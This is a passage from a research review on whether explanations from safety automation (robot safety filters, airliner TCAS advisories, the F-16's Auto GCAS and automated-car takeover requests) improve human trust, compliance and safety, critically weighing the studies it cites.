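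*Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani et al., 2026) trains a language model to predict in words what a planned action will lead to. Quoting that prediction is a faithful explanation only if the robot rejected the action because of it. If a separate filter made the decision, even a correct prediction is just a separate assessment of the action.

Another option is to learn from a mechanism that does use plain quantities, such as distance. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) transfers the behaviour of a filter with privileged information to one that uses only camera images. In a library, a robot with the camera-only filter slowed down and waited for a person crossing its path. In simulation, engineers could compare this filter's decisions with the distances the original filter used, to check whether "a person was too close" is usually the right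 explanation. A real robot with only a camera doesn't have those distances to confirm the explanation.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 work on these filters aims to make them safer, smoother or less restrictive. No method yet seems to identify which feature of a scene triggered a learned filter, check this against the filter's actual behaviour, and test the resulting explanation on users. Until one does, designers could run a simple check on distance or speed alongside the learned filter and give a specific cause only when that check stopped the machine. Otherwise, the robot holding the Skittles could say, "I stopped because that movement looked likely to spill the bag. I can't tell which part of it was the problem." The person would then know to try a different movement, without learning a false rule about which movements are safe.

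## Do pilots accept a safety system more readily when they can see its criteria?

There is encouraging but thin evidence that pilots are more willing to go along with a safety system when they can see its criteria. In one small experiment, people reacted closer to the time of an alert when the display showed them a criterion for it. A later study found a benefit from training but none from changing the display. F-16 pilots seem to have accepted the ground collision avoidance system Auto GCAS mainly because it doesn't act before they would.

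Much of this research concerns the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a risk of collision, issues a "resolution advisory", a command such as "climb" or "level off". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Normally a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre, so the protection depends on whether the pilot follows the command.

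### How often pilots follow the commands

*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) begins by citing an earlier questionnaire study in which pilots reported intentionally not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7% of cases. In a simulator experiment by Pritchett and Hansman, pilots did not conform to a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. Aircraft came too close to each other more often when pilots did not conform.

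A more recent study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*). It compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the commanded one at three times after the first advisory, leaving out advisories that had already ended.

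| How the pilot flew the advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weakly | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessively | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |

The 8-second column is a strict test because international standards allow a pilot 5 seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual rate of descent. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assumed may only just be descending fast enough after 8 seconds. But slow reactions can't fully explain the low compliance, because the share of "climb" advisories that pilots followed correctly didn't rise with more time. It was 22% at 8 seconds, 21% at 12 and 14% at 16, though the last figure is based on only 42 advisories.

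The radar data show that poor compliance is still common, but these percentages are not comparable with the 24.7% from the 1990s, which counted deliberate refusals. Radar can't distinguish a pilot who rejects a command from one who flies it badly, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the reasons. Nobody seems to have a reliable current figure for deliberate refusals. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey*, earlier estimates of how often pilots did not follow advisories ranged from 1% to 35%, so the organisation surveyed pilots itself and received 3,800 responses.

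### Why pilots check

Pritchett and Hansman give three reasons why a pilot might want to confirm a command before obeying it.

Pilots may worry that the system will miss a danger or command too weak a response, and they rarely get to see it work. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one advisory per 6,567 flight hours in the European data, so a pilot could fly for years without experiencing one. Pilots may also worry that the system will command an unnecessary manoeuvre. Designers make such systems cautious because sensors are imprecise and other aircraft are unpredictable, but the resulting false activations look like faults to a pilot. Even if each one does little harm, together they erode trust in everything the system displays.

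The pilot may also have information that the system lacks. In the questionnaire study, pilots said they sometimes ignored TCAS, or turned its commands off, when they could see the other aircraft or had learned its intentions over the radio. The most common advisory in Europe, "level off", often arises in a similar way. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and is 500 feet below its assigned altitude, while another is flying level 1,000 feet above that altitude. The first aircraft would reach the second one's altitude in 30 seconds if it kept climbing, but its pilot knows that it will level off in 10. Drozdowski and Michalski explain that TCAS calculates the risk from the aircraft's closing speed and vertical speeds, so it may issue an advisory in such cases even though air traffic control has separated them correctly.

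Being able to see the other aircraft can't be the whole explanation for why pilots ignore advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots also often failed to follow them at high altitude, although people in aviation generally believe this happens mostly at low altitude, where the other aircraft is easier to see. Above about 29,000 feet, only 4 of 28 "climb" advisories were flown correctly after 8 seconds.

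The last reason is that pilots may have more confidence in their own judgement than in the system's. Pritchett and Hansman think nobody can predict which one pilots will follow if they have equal confidence in both.

Even when the pilot ends up agreeing, checking takes time and adds to the workload that the system was supposed to reduce. Checking is also hard to see in compliance figures, because a pilot who obeys after checking looks much the same as one who obeys out of trust. Making the commands mandatory would be one remedy, but it would give up the benefit of a pilot who sometimes knows better. Pritchett and Hansman preferred to make checking easier by displaying the system's predictions and thresholds.

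### Putting the criterion on the display

An experiment tested this idea with 12 people, none of them airline crew. Three were flight instructors, six had some flying experience, and three were students with none. Each completed 36 runs in a simulator, flying an approach with another aircraft on a parallel path. They had to indicate when the other aircraft was blundering towards them. In some runs they also received automatic alerts, but they were free to use their own judgement.

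The alerts used one of two criteria. The simpler criterion was a fixed zone between the two approach paths that neither aircraft should enter. It was intuitive because it matched how participants in earlier experiments had reacted, but it was less effective at preventing collisions. The more effective criterion came from prototype alerting logic developed at MIT, and its shape on the display changed every second as new data arrived.

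The experiment combined three displays with three alert conditions. One display showed only the traffic, one added the zone, and one added the MIT criterion. The alerts followed the zone, followed the MIT criterion, or were absent. Each combination appeared in four traffic scenarios, making 36 runs. Pritchett and Hansman use "consonance" for cases where the display shows the criterion that the alert uses, and "dissonance" for cases where it shows a different one.

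| Alerts based on | Display shows | Relationship | Reactions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zone | None | Closer to when the zone criterion would have triggered | Yes |
| None | MIT criterion | None | Closer to when the MIT criterion would have triggered | Yes |
| Zone | Zone | Consonance | Closer to the alert | Yes |
| Zone | MIT criterion | Dissonance | Closer to the alert | Yes |
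| MIT criterion | MIT criterion | Consonance | Quickest response to the alert | No, only a trend |
| MIT criterion | Zone | Dissonance | Furthest from the alert | No, only a trend |

(The significant results are comparisons with the display that showed only traffic.)

Pritchett and Hansman conclude that consonance significantly improved agreement with the alerts, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. With zone alerts, the dissonant display also brought reactions significantly closer to the alert, so showing any criterion seems to have helped. With MIT alerts, reactions followed the pattern the theory predicts but varied too much for a sample of 12 people to establish it. The MIT alerts were also of most practical interest because they used the better criterion.

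The clearest finding is that people's judgement moved towards whatever criterion they could see, even without an alert. People who saw the zone criterion moved towards it even though, in half of the scenarios, it would have triggered a false alarm or acted before the MIT criterion. A visible criterion may therefore increase agreement with poor alerts as well as good ones. Even with the MIT display, participants did not react well enough to avoid collisions consistently.

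Participants also described ways of using the alerts other than as commands. Some treated an alert as one more piece of evidence, some as a prompt to look at the situation, and some as confirmation when it matched their own decision.

A later study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), found that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, but that a training programme was effective. Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. An "Auto RA" option increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, where one aircraft must climb through the other's altitude. These results don't strictly conflict with the earlier study, which measured something different. A display might help pilots recognise a danger at about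 the same time as the system without helping them fly the commanded manoeuvre any better.

The aviation industry has responded to the European figures with the same alternatives. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) and airline pilots, recommends recurrent training that covers how TCAS works. Airbus offers one function that helps crews follow advisories through the autopilot and flight director, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. If the second function removes advisories that pilots consider pointless, it may increase trust more than explaining them would.

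### When the logic is too complex to show

Consonance works only if the pilot can grasp the criterion quickly. Pritchett and Hansman acknowledged that some operations may need alerting logic too complex to grasp quickly, and suggested that these systems perhaps should not be used there.

The criteria of newer systems can be hard to show. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance standard for drones with remote pilots, chooses its guidance from tables that engineers compute by optimising over a probabilistic model of how encounters develop, so there is no zone or single threshold to draw. Its display helps a remote pilot stay well clear of other aircraft by marking bands of headings to avoid on a compass, and these bands can change every second.

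*User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems, one of which recommends a route. Its display shows the drone's planned path, the advised detour, the other aircraft's path and how far apart the two will pass. Pilots can see what is expected to happen, but not what triggered the advice. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of both systems in two encounters. Eight preferred the route system, and one had no preference. The pilots also rated the route system significantly higher for trust and competence, and perceived less risk with it.

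However, the two systems differed in their advice as well as their displays. In one encounter, a simulated drone following the bands repeatedly turned away from the other aircraft and back again, and ended up flying parallel to it without getting past. With the route system, the drone passed behind the other aircraft and continued to its destination. The pilots may have preferred the better manoeuvre, however it was displayed. Stroeve and colleagues also asked about transparency, but do not list it among the significant differences in their summary.

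The comparison still suggests that when logic is too complex to show, a display can leave out the calculation and show its predicted result, which a pilot can check against the traffic. Reading such a display takes time, though, and in these encounters the guidance appeared more than a minute and a half before a collision would have happened.

### A mechanism that does not ask

The F-16's Auto GCAS gives the pilot far less time. It also flies the recovery itself, so the pilot has no command to disobey. Pilots' acceptance still matters because they can turn the system off. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives.

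Engineers dealt with this partly by basing the criterion on pilots' own limits. In flight tests described in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so that engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

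Pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it met two conditions. It had to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and it had to begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when such a recovery could still clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. The requirement is demanding because the interval has to cover all the errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery path.

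Auto GCAS doesn't rely on warning the pilot because a warning would have to come too early. Earlier work had shown that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning would therefore have to come at least 2 seconds before the last safe moment, but pilots tolerate one no earlier than 1.5 seconds before it. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a warning system can't avoid nuisance warnings, so the recovery has to be automatic.

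The same calculation rules out an explanation that the pilot has to read and assess before the recovery starts. A message such as "Terrain ahead, pulling up" would have to appear so early that it would itself become a nuisance. It also wouldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness, as the student had in the 2016 incident over Arizona.

Before the system acts, pilots can see a pair of chevrons, or arrowheads, on the head-up display. Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that the chevrons appear on the left and right when the system detects a potential collision, and move towards each other as the danger grows. They meet when the pilot has 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, and the recovery then begins. In Pritchett and Hansman's terms, this is a consonant display, because the pilot watches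 the quantity that triggers the recovery approach its threshold. The chevrons contain no words, but a trained pilot can tell from them that the system is about to act and what will make it act.

### What made pilots trust it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown Auto GCAS during its development. Their paper, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), reports that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots said that it did not act sooner than they would have pulled up themselves.

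In the test flights, engineers achieved consonance by building the system around the pilots' own criterion rather than teaching pilots the system's. When Auto GCAS acts, an alert pilot would already want to pull up, so there is little to dispute. This was possible because pilots were willing to wait until very late but still left enough time to recover. In the parallel approaches, however, the criterion that people found intuitive was worse at preventing collisions, so building an alert around it would have made it less safe.

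The test pilots also trusted the system because its roll and 5 g pull-up were familiar from their training. A pilot who knows the manoeuvre doesn't need an explanation of what the aircraft is doing.

Experience with the system also affected trust. Eleven of the test pilots plotted their trust in Auto GCAS against how capable they thought it was, once for when they began working with it and once for the end. Most initially trusted it less than its capability justified, then moved towards calibrated trust but remained slightly sceptical. The 15 engineers whom Niedober and colleagues surveyed described a similar change, which they attributed to test data. When asked how much automation they would accept in this system, 64% of the pilots chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. Those with the least exposure to Auto GCAS chose the lowest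 levels.

Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that some of their trust in the system came from their good opinion of the engineers and managers, before they ever flew it. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

Reputation could also do harm. The researchers heard gossip that Auto GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Some pilots thought they had flown with it when they had used a different system. A cockpit message is a poor way to correct such beliefs, because a pilot who distrusts the system may have turned it off before there is an intervention to explain.

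Pilot culture was another obstacle. Some people in the Air Force thought that crashes into the ground "weed out the weak" and that good pilots therefore did not need Auto GCAS. Several test pilots described the system as valuable for their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. Showing these pilots the trigger condition would not address their objection that they will never meet it.

### Explaining before the event

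These findings suggest that an explanation given beforehand can teach pilots things that a message during the intervention can't. Training can cover the trigger condition, the manoeuvre and the situations in which the system does not activate, and pilots have time to ask questions. A display like the chevrons then shows them when this knowledge applies, so during the recovery they only have to recognise what is happening. Pritchett and Fleming's result for training also supports explaining the system beforehand, as does the rarity of TCAS advisories, since pilots can't learn from events they almost never experience.

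Explaining the criterion in advance helps pilots anticipate an intervention, but it also shows them how much margin they have left to use up. Some test pilots worried that others would use the chevrons to judge how close they could fly to the ground. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably with it. Pilots disagreed strongly about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development typically wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

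Interviews are good evidence of what pilots noticed and cared about, including things the researchers might not have thought to ask about, such as the rumours, but they can't show how much each factor contributed to trust. The test pilots experienced the late trigger, the familiar manoeuvre, the chevrons and the training together, so their trust might have been just as high without the chevrons. Pilots may also be wrong about why they trust something.

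All 15 test pilots had worked on the system they were judging, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have biased the results in its favour. The papers by Koltai and by Lyons come from the same research project and both describe 15 test pilots, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Line pilots might react differently because they have less exposure to the system and had no part in its design.

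The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its operational fleet in September 2014, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Research then turned to the F-16 pilots who use the system in service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with these pilots from the first year of a field study. They are a more representative sample, but interviews still can't separate the effect of seeing the system's criteria from the effect of it rarely getting in the way.

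An experiment could test whether pilots accept the system more readily when they can see its criteria. Koltai and colleagues propose giving the chevrons to some pilots in a simulator and not to others, then comparing how low they fly and how much they trust the system. Training some pilots in each group on the trigger condition would also show whether the chevrons help pilots who already understand the system or mostly make up for a lack of training.

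## Do explanations help drivers when the car brakes or hands back control?

Explanations make drivers feel that they understand why the car acted, but there is little evidence that they make people drive more safely. Pilots can learn in training what triggers a system, whereas a driver who is reading email when the car asks them to take over has only a few seconds, which may be too short to hear a reason and use it. The same explanation can be useful half a minute earlier or after the danger has passed. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and most participants were young adults.

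### A voice just before the brakes

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an early, often-cited experiment in which 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically when something such as debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. About one second before the car braked, a voice told one group how the car was acting, a second group why, and a third group both. The fourth group heard neither.

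| Version | Message | How drivers felt | Times the car ran over the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | In between | In between |
| How | "Car is braking" | In between | Most (2.81 on average) |
| Why | "Obstacle ahead" | Most positive | In between, no different from silence |
| How and why | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" | Least positive | Fewest (1.06 on average) |

(The paper's printed averages for feelings run the opposite way from its description of the scale, so that column follows the written account.)

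Drivers who heard about the obstacle, whether or not the voice also announced the braking, rated the car significantly higher on a scale that combined "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable".

The driving results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Koo and colleagues write that "why" information led to better driving, but "Obstacle ahead" alone made no difference compared with silence, and helped only when the voice also announced the braking. They did not report a test of whether the combined message was better than no message. Of the six driving measures they compared, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, only the road-edge count differed. If the six measures were independent, a difference this large would appear in at least one of them by chance about 6% of the time.

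The road-edge count also covers the whole drive, not just the seconds before and after the car braked. If the messages did affect the count, they probably changed how attentively people drove in general rather than how well they responded to a particular obstacle.

### Why drivers liked the reason alone

Koo and colleagues expected drivers to prefer the combined message, but they think it gave drivers too much to process at once. Drivers had to take in both the car's action and the hazard, and decide which to think about first. "Obstacle ahead" is shorter, and a driver who knows that the car brakes for obstacles can infer that it will brake. Drivers also feel the braking, so announcing it may seem unnecessary.

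Timing may also be part of the answer. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 2.5 words a second, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, so the driver hears all of it before the car brakes. In the combined message, the word "obstacle" comes after two seconds, when the car has already been braking for one second. Those drivers felt the car brake before they heard why, which could easily have made them anxious.

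Koo and colleagues suggest that drivers who heard the combined message drove most safely because it kept them feeling responsible for the car. "Car is braking" on its own may lead drivers to think the car is in charge and pay less attention even to steering, which the car never controlled. Adding the obstacle gives them something to look for. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure drivers' sense of responsibility or how much information they had to process. Hearing more about a danger could even have caused both the anxiety and the careful driving, since drivers may then watch the road more closely.

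Koo and colleagues recommend giving both pieces of information in critical situations and only the reason in less critical ones. The evidence for this is thin, but the experiment shows why designers shouldn't choose a message by its popularity, since drivers drove best with the combined message even though they liked it least.

### Explaining a takeover afterwards

Automatic braking usually leaves the driver in charge. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then issues a takeover request. *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?* (Körber, Bengler and Prasch, 2017) tested whether explaining these requests affects trust and acceptance. Forty people each experienced three takeovers in a simulator, some with more obvious causes than others. Half received an explanation after each request, and half received none. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi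 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the explanation came 14 seconds after the request.

People who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. This perceived understanding may differ from the ability to predict when the car will next hand back control. Both groups rated their acceptance of the system equally high before and after the drive.

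Körber and colleagues conclude that explanations had no overall effect on trust. Takeover requests did not reduce trust among people who received no explanations, but among people who received them, trust fell after one of the three takeovers, the one caused by roadworks. This single drop is only weak evidence that explanations can reduce trust.

An explanation that is accurate and easy to understand could still lower trust by revealing what the car can't do. A driver who takes over without knowing why may assume that the car had met something exceptional. That driver may trust the car less after learning that it can't cope with roadworks, which human drivers manage all the time.

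A fall in trust is desirable if the driver trusted the car too much. Suppose a driver believes the car can handle 99 out of 100 roadworks, but it can actually handle only 80. An explanation that lowers the driver's estimate to 85 brings it much closer to the car's real ability, and the driver may now look up when roadworks signs appear. The fall would be harmful if the driver also began to distrust the car on an open motorway, where it is reliable, and switched it off or kept braking unnecessarily.

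A general trust rating can't distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers would need to ask about trust in particular situations, or observe whether drivers watch the road more closely than before near roadworks but not elsewhere. Without such a test, they can't rule out that the problem lies in the group whose trust stayed the same.

Bairy and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a delayed explanation can improve awareness of the situation. But the experiment compared a late explanation with none, so it doesn't show that a late explanation is better than an early one.

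### Earlier notice, with and without a reason

Drivers may value advance notice more than being told the reason. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through a city. Each participant had four takeovers near a construction zone, where another vehicle was also behaving dangerously. A beep signalled them to take over 15 seconds before the critical point, and three of the four versions of the alert added speech.

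| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Reason only | Nothing | Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice only | "In 15 seconds, you will get a handover request" | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice and reason | Notice and the reason | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Thirteen people ranked the advance notice with a reason first, and sixteen ranked the beep alone last. Both versions with advance notice ranked significantly higher than both versions without it. Adding a reason to the advance notice made only a tiny, non-significant difference, and giving the reason after the beep was not significantly better than the beep alone. People therefore seem to have preferred the advance notice mostly for the extra 15 seconds.

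Adding the reason also seems to have undone much of the benefit of the early notice, since people reported more than twice as much time pressure with the notice and reason together as with the notice alone. Time pressure differed significantly across the four versions, but Wiehr and colleagues did not report a test comparing these two. Eight participants said that the version with both took too long or gave too much information. One participant who heard the reason after the beep said they understood that it was time to take over, but "then I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

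Trust did not differ between the versions. The researchers had planned for 48 participants but tested fewer because the pandemic closed the university, so the experiment may have missed smaller effects. They reported preferences, workload and trust but not how well people drove, so the result doesn't show that advance notice makes takeovers safer.

Many hazards also don't allow 30 seconds' notice. A car can know about roadworks from a map or from other vehicles, but Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge that it can't realistically foresee half a minute ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light. Requests can also come too early. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that takeovers go better when drivers have somewhat more time than they need, but get worse again when the allowance is unnecessarily long.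 According to one study it cites, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. An early notice of when the actual request will come might avoid this.

### How long it takes to hear and use a reason

To help with a takeover, an explanation has to come early enough for the driver to hear, understand and act on it. Bairy and colleagues tried to measure the minimum time with 17 people playing a game on a laptop. A colour name appeared on the screen, and players moved an avatar between three lanes to collect coins of that colour. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the single word. The researchers consider this close to the three seconds their earlier model predicted as the best lead time for a simple explanation.

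That figure is a rough guide at most. The experiment did not compare different lead times, so it can't show that three seconds is best. Some people also need longer than the average, and collecting coins is much easier than regaining control of a moving car.

Takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average. The average in real cars from four manufacturers was 1.14 seconds, so simulator times may not apply directly to the road. The people in those cars may also have been more alert than ordinary drivers who had been watching a film.

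Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 210 metres ahead, seven seconds away. The car issues a spoken takeover request and keeps its speed until the driver acts. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the driver needs 30²/(2 × 7.5) = 60 metres to stop. The driver therefore has to start braking within 150 metres, or 5 seconds.

Assume that the voice speaks 2.5 words a second and that the driver starts braking 2.7 seconds after hearing the word that prompts the action. The car could use either of these messages:

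- Short: "Take over. Stopped lorry ahead."
- Long: "Please take over driving now, because the sensors have detected a stationary lorry blocking our lane."

| Time after the message starts | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|
| Driver has heard "take over" | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| Driver has heard "lorry" | 1.6 s | 5.2 s |
| Driver who acts on "take over" starts braking | 3.5 s | 3.9 s |
| Driver who waits to hear "lorry" starts braking | 4.3 s | 7.9 s |
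| Last moment to start braking | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |

With the short message, even a driver who waits for the reason can stop in time. With the long one, a driver who waits for the reason hears it too late to brake and hits the lorry. A driver who acts on "take over" will stop in time, but hears about the lorry 1.3 seconds after starting to brake. By then the reason can't help the driver decide to brake, and it may distract them from braking.

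In general, the car has to finish giving the reason within T − v/2a − t seconds, where T is the warning time, v/2a is the braking distance expressed as seconds of travel at the original speed, and t is the driver's response time. Here that is 7 − 2 − 2.7 = 2.3 seconds, enough for five words. For an older driver who needs 4.3 seconds to respond, it is 0.7 seconds, enough for one word. With 15 seconds' warning, the average driver could hear 25 words in time.

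These numbers are somewhat pessimistic because drivers can look up and reach for the wheel while the voice is still speaking, and they may see the lorry before hearing about it. But the calculation still suggests putting the instruction and the hazard at the start of the message. One of the reasons in Wiehr and colleagues' experiment is 35 words long in its English version, which would take 14 of the 15 seconds available. It mentions the dangerous car within the first eight words, but the next 16 give details, such as the possibility that its driver was ill or drunk, before it repeats the instruction to take over.

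### Before, during or after

In emergency braking, even a one-word explanation given as the car starts to brake comes too late to help the driver respond. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 15 metres per second with an object 20 metres ahead, would stop just short of the object in about 2.7 seconds. An average driver would only be starting to respond to the spoken explanation by the time the car had stopped.

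Drivers may still look for a reason while the car is acting. In a study of cars that override the driver, Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that drivers glanced at the display more often when the car took control from them than when it blocked their control. They call for clear communication during such interventions. Any display would have to be readable at a glance, because drivers aren't looking at the road while they read it.

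An explanation given afterwards doesn't have to fit into a few seconds, but the driver may still be busy. Wiehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers took about 40 seconds to regain stable control. An explanation 14 seconds after the takeover request, as in Körber and colleagues' experiment, could therefore come too early for some drivers. It could wait until the next stop unless the hazard remains.

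| Timing | Time available | What the driver can do with a reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, if the car can predict the problem | Put down the phone, look for the hazard, prepare to steer or brake | Drivers prefer advance notice, but the reason adds little to their preference |
| During | Usually a few seconds | Act on a few words, a symbol or a vibration | Mixed results for reaction time and smoothness |
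| After | As long as the driver needs, once driving is stable | Learn when the car may do this again | Drivers feel they understand more, with no overall change in trust |

The best time to explain therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A driver who has to avoid the lorry needs a few words immediately, but one who wants to know whether the car will hand back control at every stopped lorry needs a fuller answer, which can come later.

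### Information without sentences

Symbols and vibrations may convey information faster than speech. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested them on 40 people in a simulator. Half wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise to simulate hearing loss. A construction zone blocked the middle lane, and drivers had to take over and steer round it.

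Drivers received the takeover signals on a screen, as vibrations in the seat, or both. A plain signal only alerted the driver, an instructional one indicated which way to steer, and an informative one indicated which side another car was approaching on from behind. Drivers reacted fastest to plain signals. But when the screen and vibration were combined, plain signals led to the most abrupt manoeuvres and informative ones to the smoothest. Simulated hearing loss had no significant overall effect.

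Drivers who knew about the approaching car may have taken slightly longer to react but used that time to plan a better manoeuvre. A test that measured only reaction time would have favoured the plain alert. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) likewise warns that a faster takeover is not necessarily safer, and recommends also measuring how hard drivers brake and how much room they leave. On real roads, drivers of cars with less advanced automation often take over without being asked, which experiments built around takeover requests don't cover.

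The informative signal in Chu and colleagues' experiment described a hazard that drivers needed to consider when changing lanes, rather than the construction zone ahead that made the car hand back control. During a takeover, knowing what could go wrong next may help drivers more than knowing the cause of the request, especially when they can see the cause through the windscreen. Each participant experienced 18 takeovers in one session, whereas an ordinary driver might first encounter the signal in an emergency.

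Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, measured a much smaller benefit. Forty-five people watched videos of a road and pressed buttons to change speed or lane. A cue that told them which change to prepare for made them about 40 milliseconds faster than a general warning. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 1.2 metres in that time. When an unrelated word puzzle interrupted them after the cue, the benefit fell from 50 milliseconds to 37. The cue didn't explain why the change was needed, and pressing a button in a laboratory is very different from taking over a car. Still, the result suggests that an interruption such as a phone call just after a takeover request can reduce the benefit of a more informative message.

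### Letting the driver ask for more

A car could also give a short message and explain further only if the driver asks. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared this with giving the full explanation at once. Thirty people drove in a simulator with a small humanoid robot that spoke to them about events such as roadworks and fog. On the first drive, the robot always said what was happening and why. On the second, a different robot said only what was happening, and drivers could request more information up to twice per event.

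Eighteen people preferred the full explanation at once, and twelve preferred to ask. Those who preferred the full explanation said it gave them more confidence and saved them from having to ask, which some thought could be dangerous during a takeover. Those who preferred to ask found the shorter messages less distracting and liked controlling what they heard. Participants also rated the robot that waited to be asked as faster and easier to interact with, but said it took more effort.

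Nine of the 30 drivers never used the option, and only three asked about more than four events, so the experiment mostly compared long messages with short ones. Drivers took over equally quickly with both, but the researchers timed them from when the robot finished saying "please take over", which excludes any time they spent listening before that.

For half the participants, a third of the information was wrong. With the robot that waited, these drivers obeyed fewer takeover requests than drivers who received accurate information, but with full explanations, the two groups obeyed about equally often. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that fuller explanations can make people trust an unreliable system too much.

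The order of the drives makes all these comparisons uncertain. Everyone heard the full explanations first, so by the second drive they had more practice and already knew what kind of information was available. Every version gave drivers some information, and the car avoided the obstacle even if the driver ignored the request, so the experiment can't show whether explanations made takeovers safer than a simple alert would have.

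### Reassurance in an emergency

Wording can affect how safe people feel, which is not the same as how safe they are. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2025), Jin, Fang and colleagues showed 270 people short videos of an automated car following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking in an emergency. Each person saw three versions of one situation. In the first the car only stated what it was doing, in another it added a neutral reason, and in another it gave the same reason with soothing, sympathetic language.

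Both kinds of explanation reduced perceived risk and increased trust compared with the bare statement. The soothing version produced the most positive feelings, but it did not reduce perceived risk significantly more than the neutral one. The effect of wording did not differ significantly between emergency braking and the other situations. Jin and colleagues suggest that the videos may not have conveyed the urgency of a real emergency.

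People were also more satisfied with the messages about emergency braking than with those about following a vehicle, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that people want more transparency in dangerous situations. But satisfaction was about the same whether or not the car gave a reason, which weakens that interpretation. They also analyzed each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which makes the difference between situations look more certain than it is.

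The danger in each video was the same whatever the car said, so lower risk ratings don't mean people judged the danger more accurately. During a takeover, soothing words also take time, and a driver who needs to brake within seconds probably shouldn't feel too calm.

### When the car should say nothing

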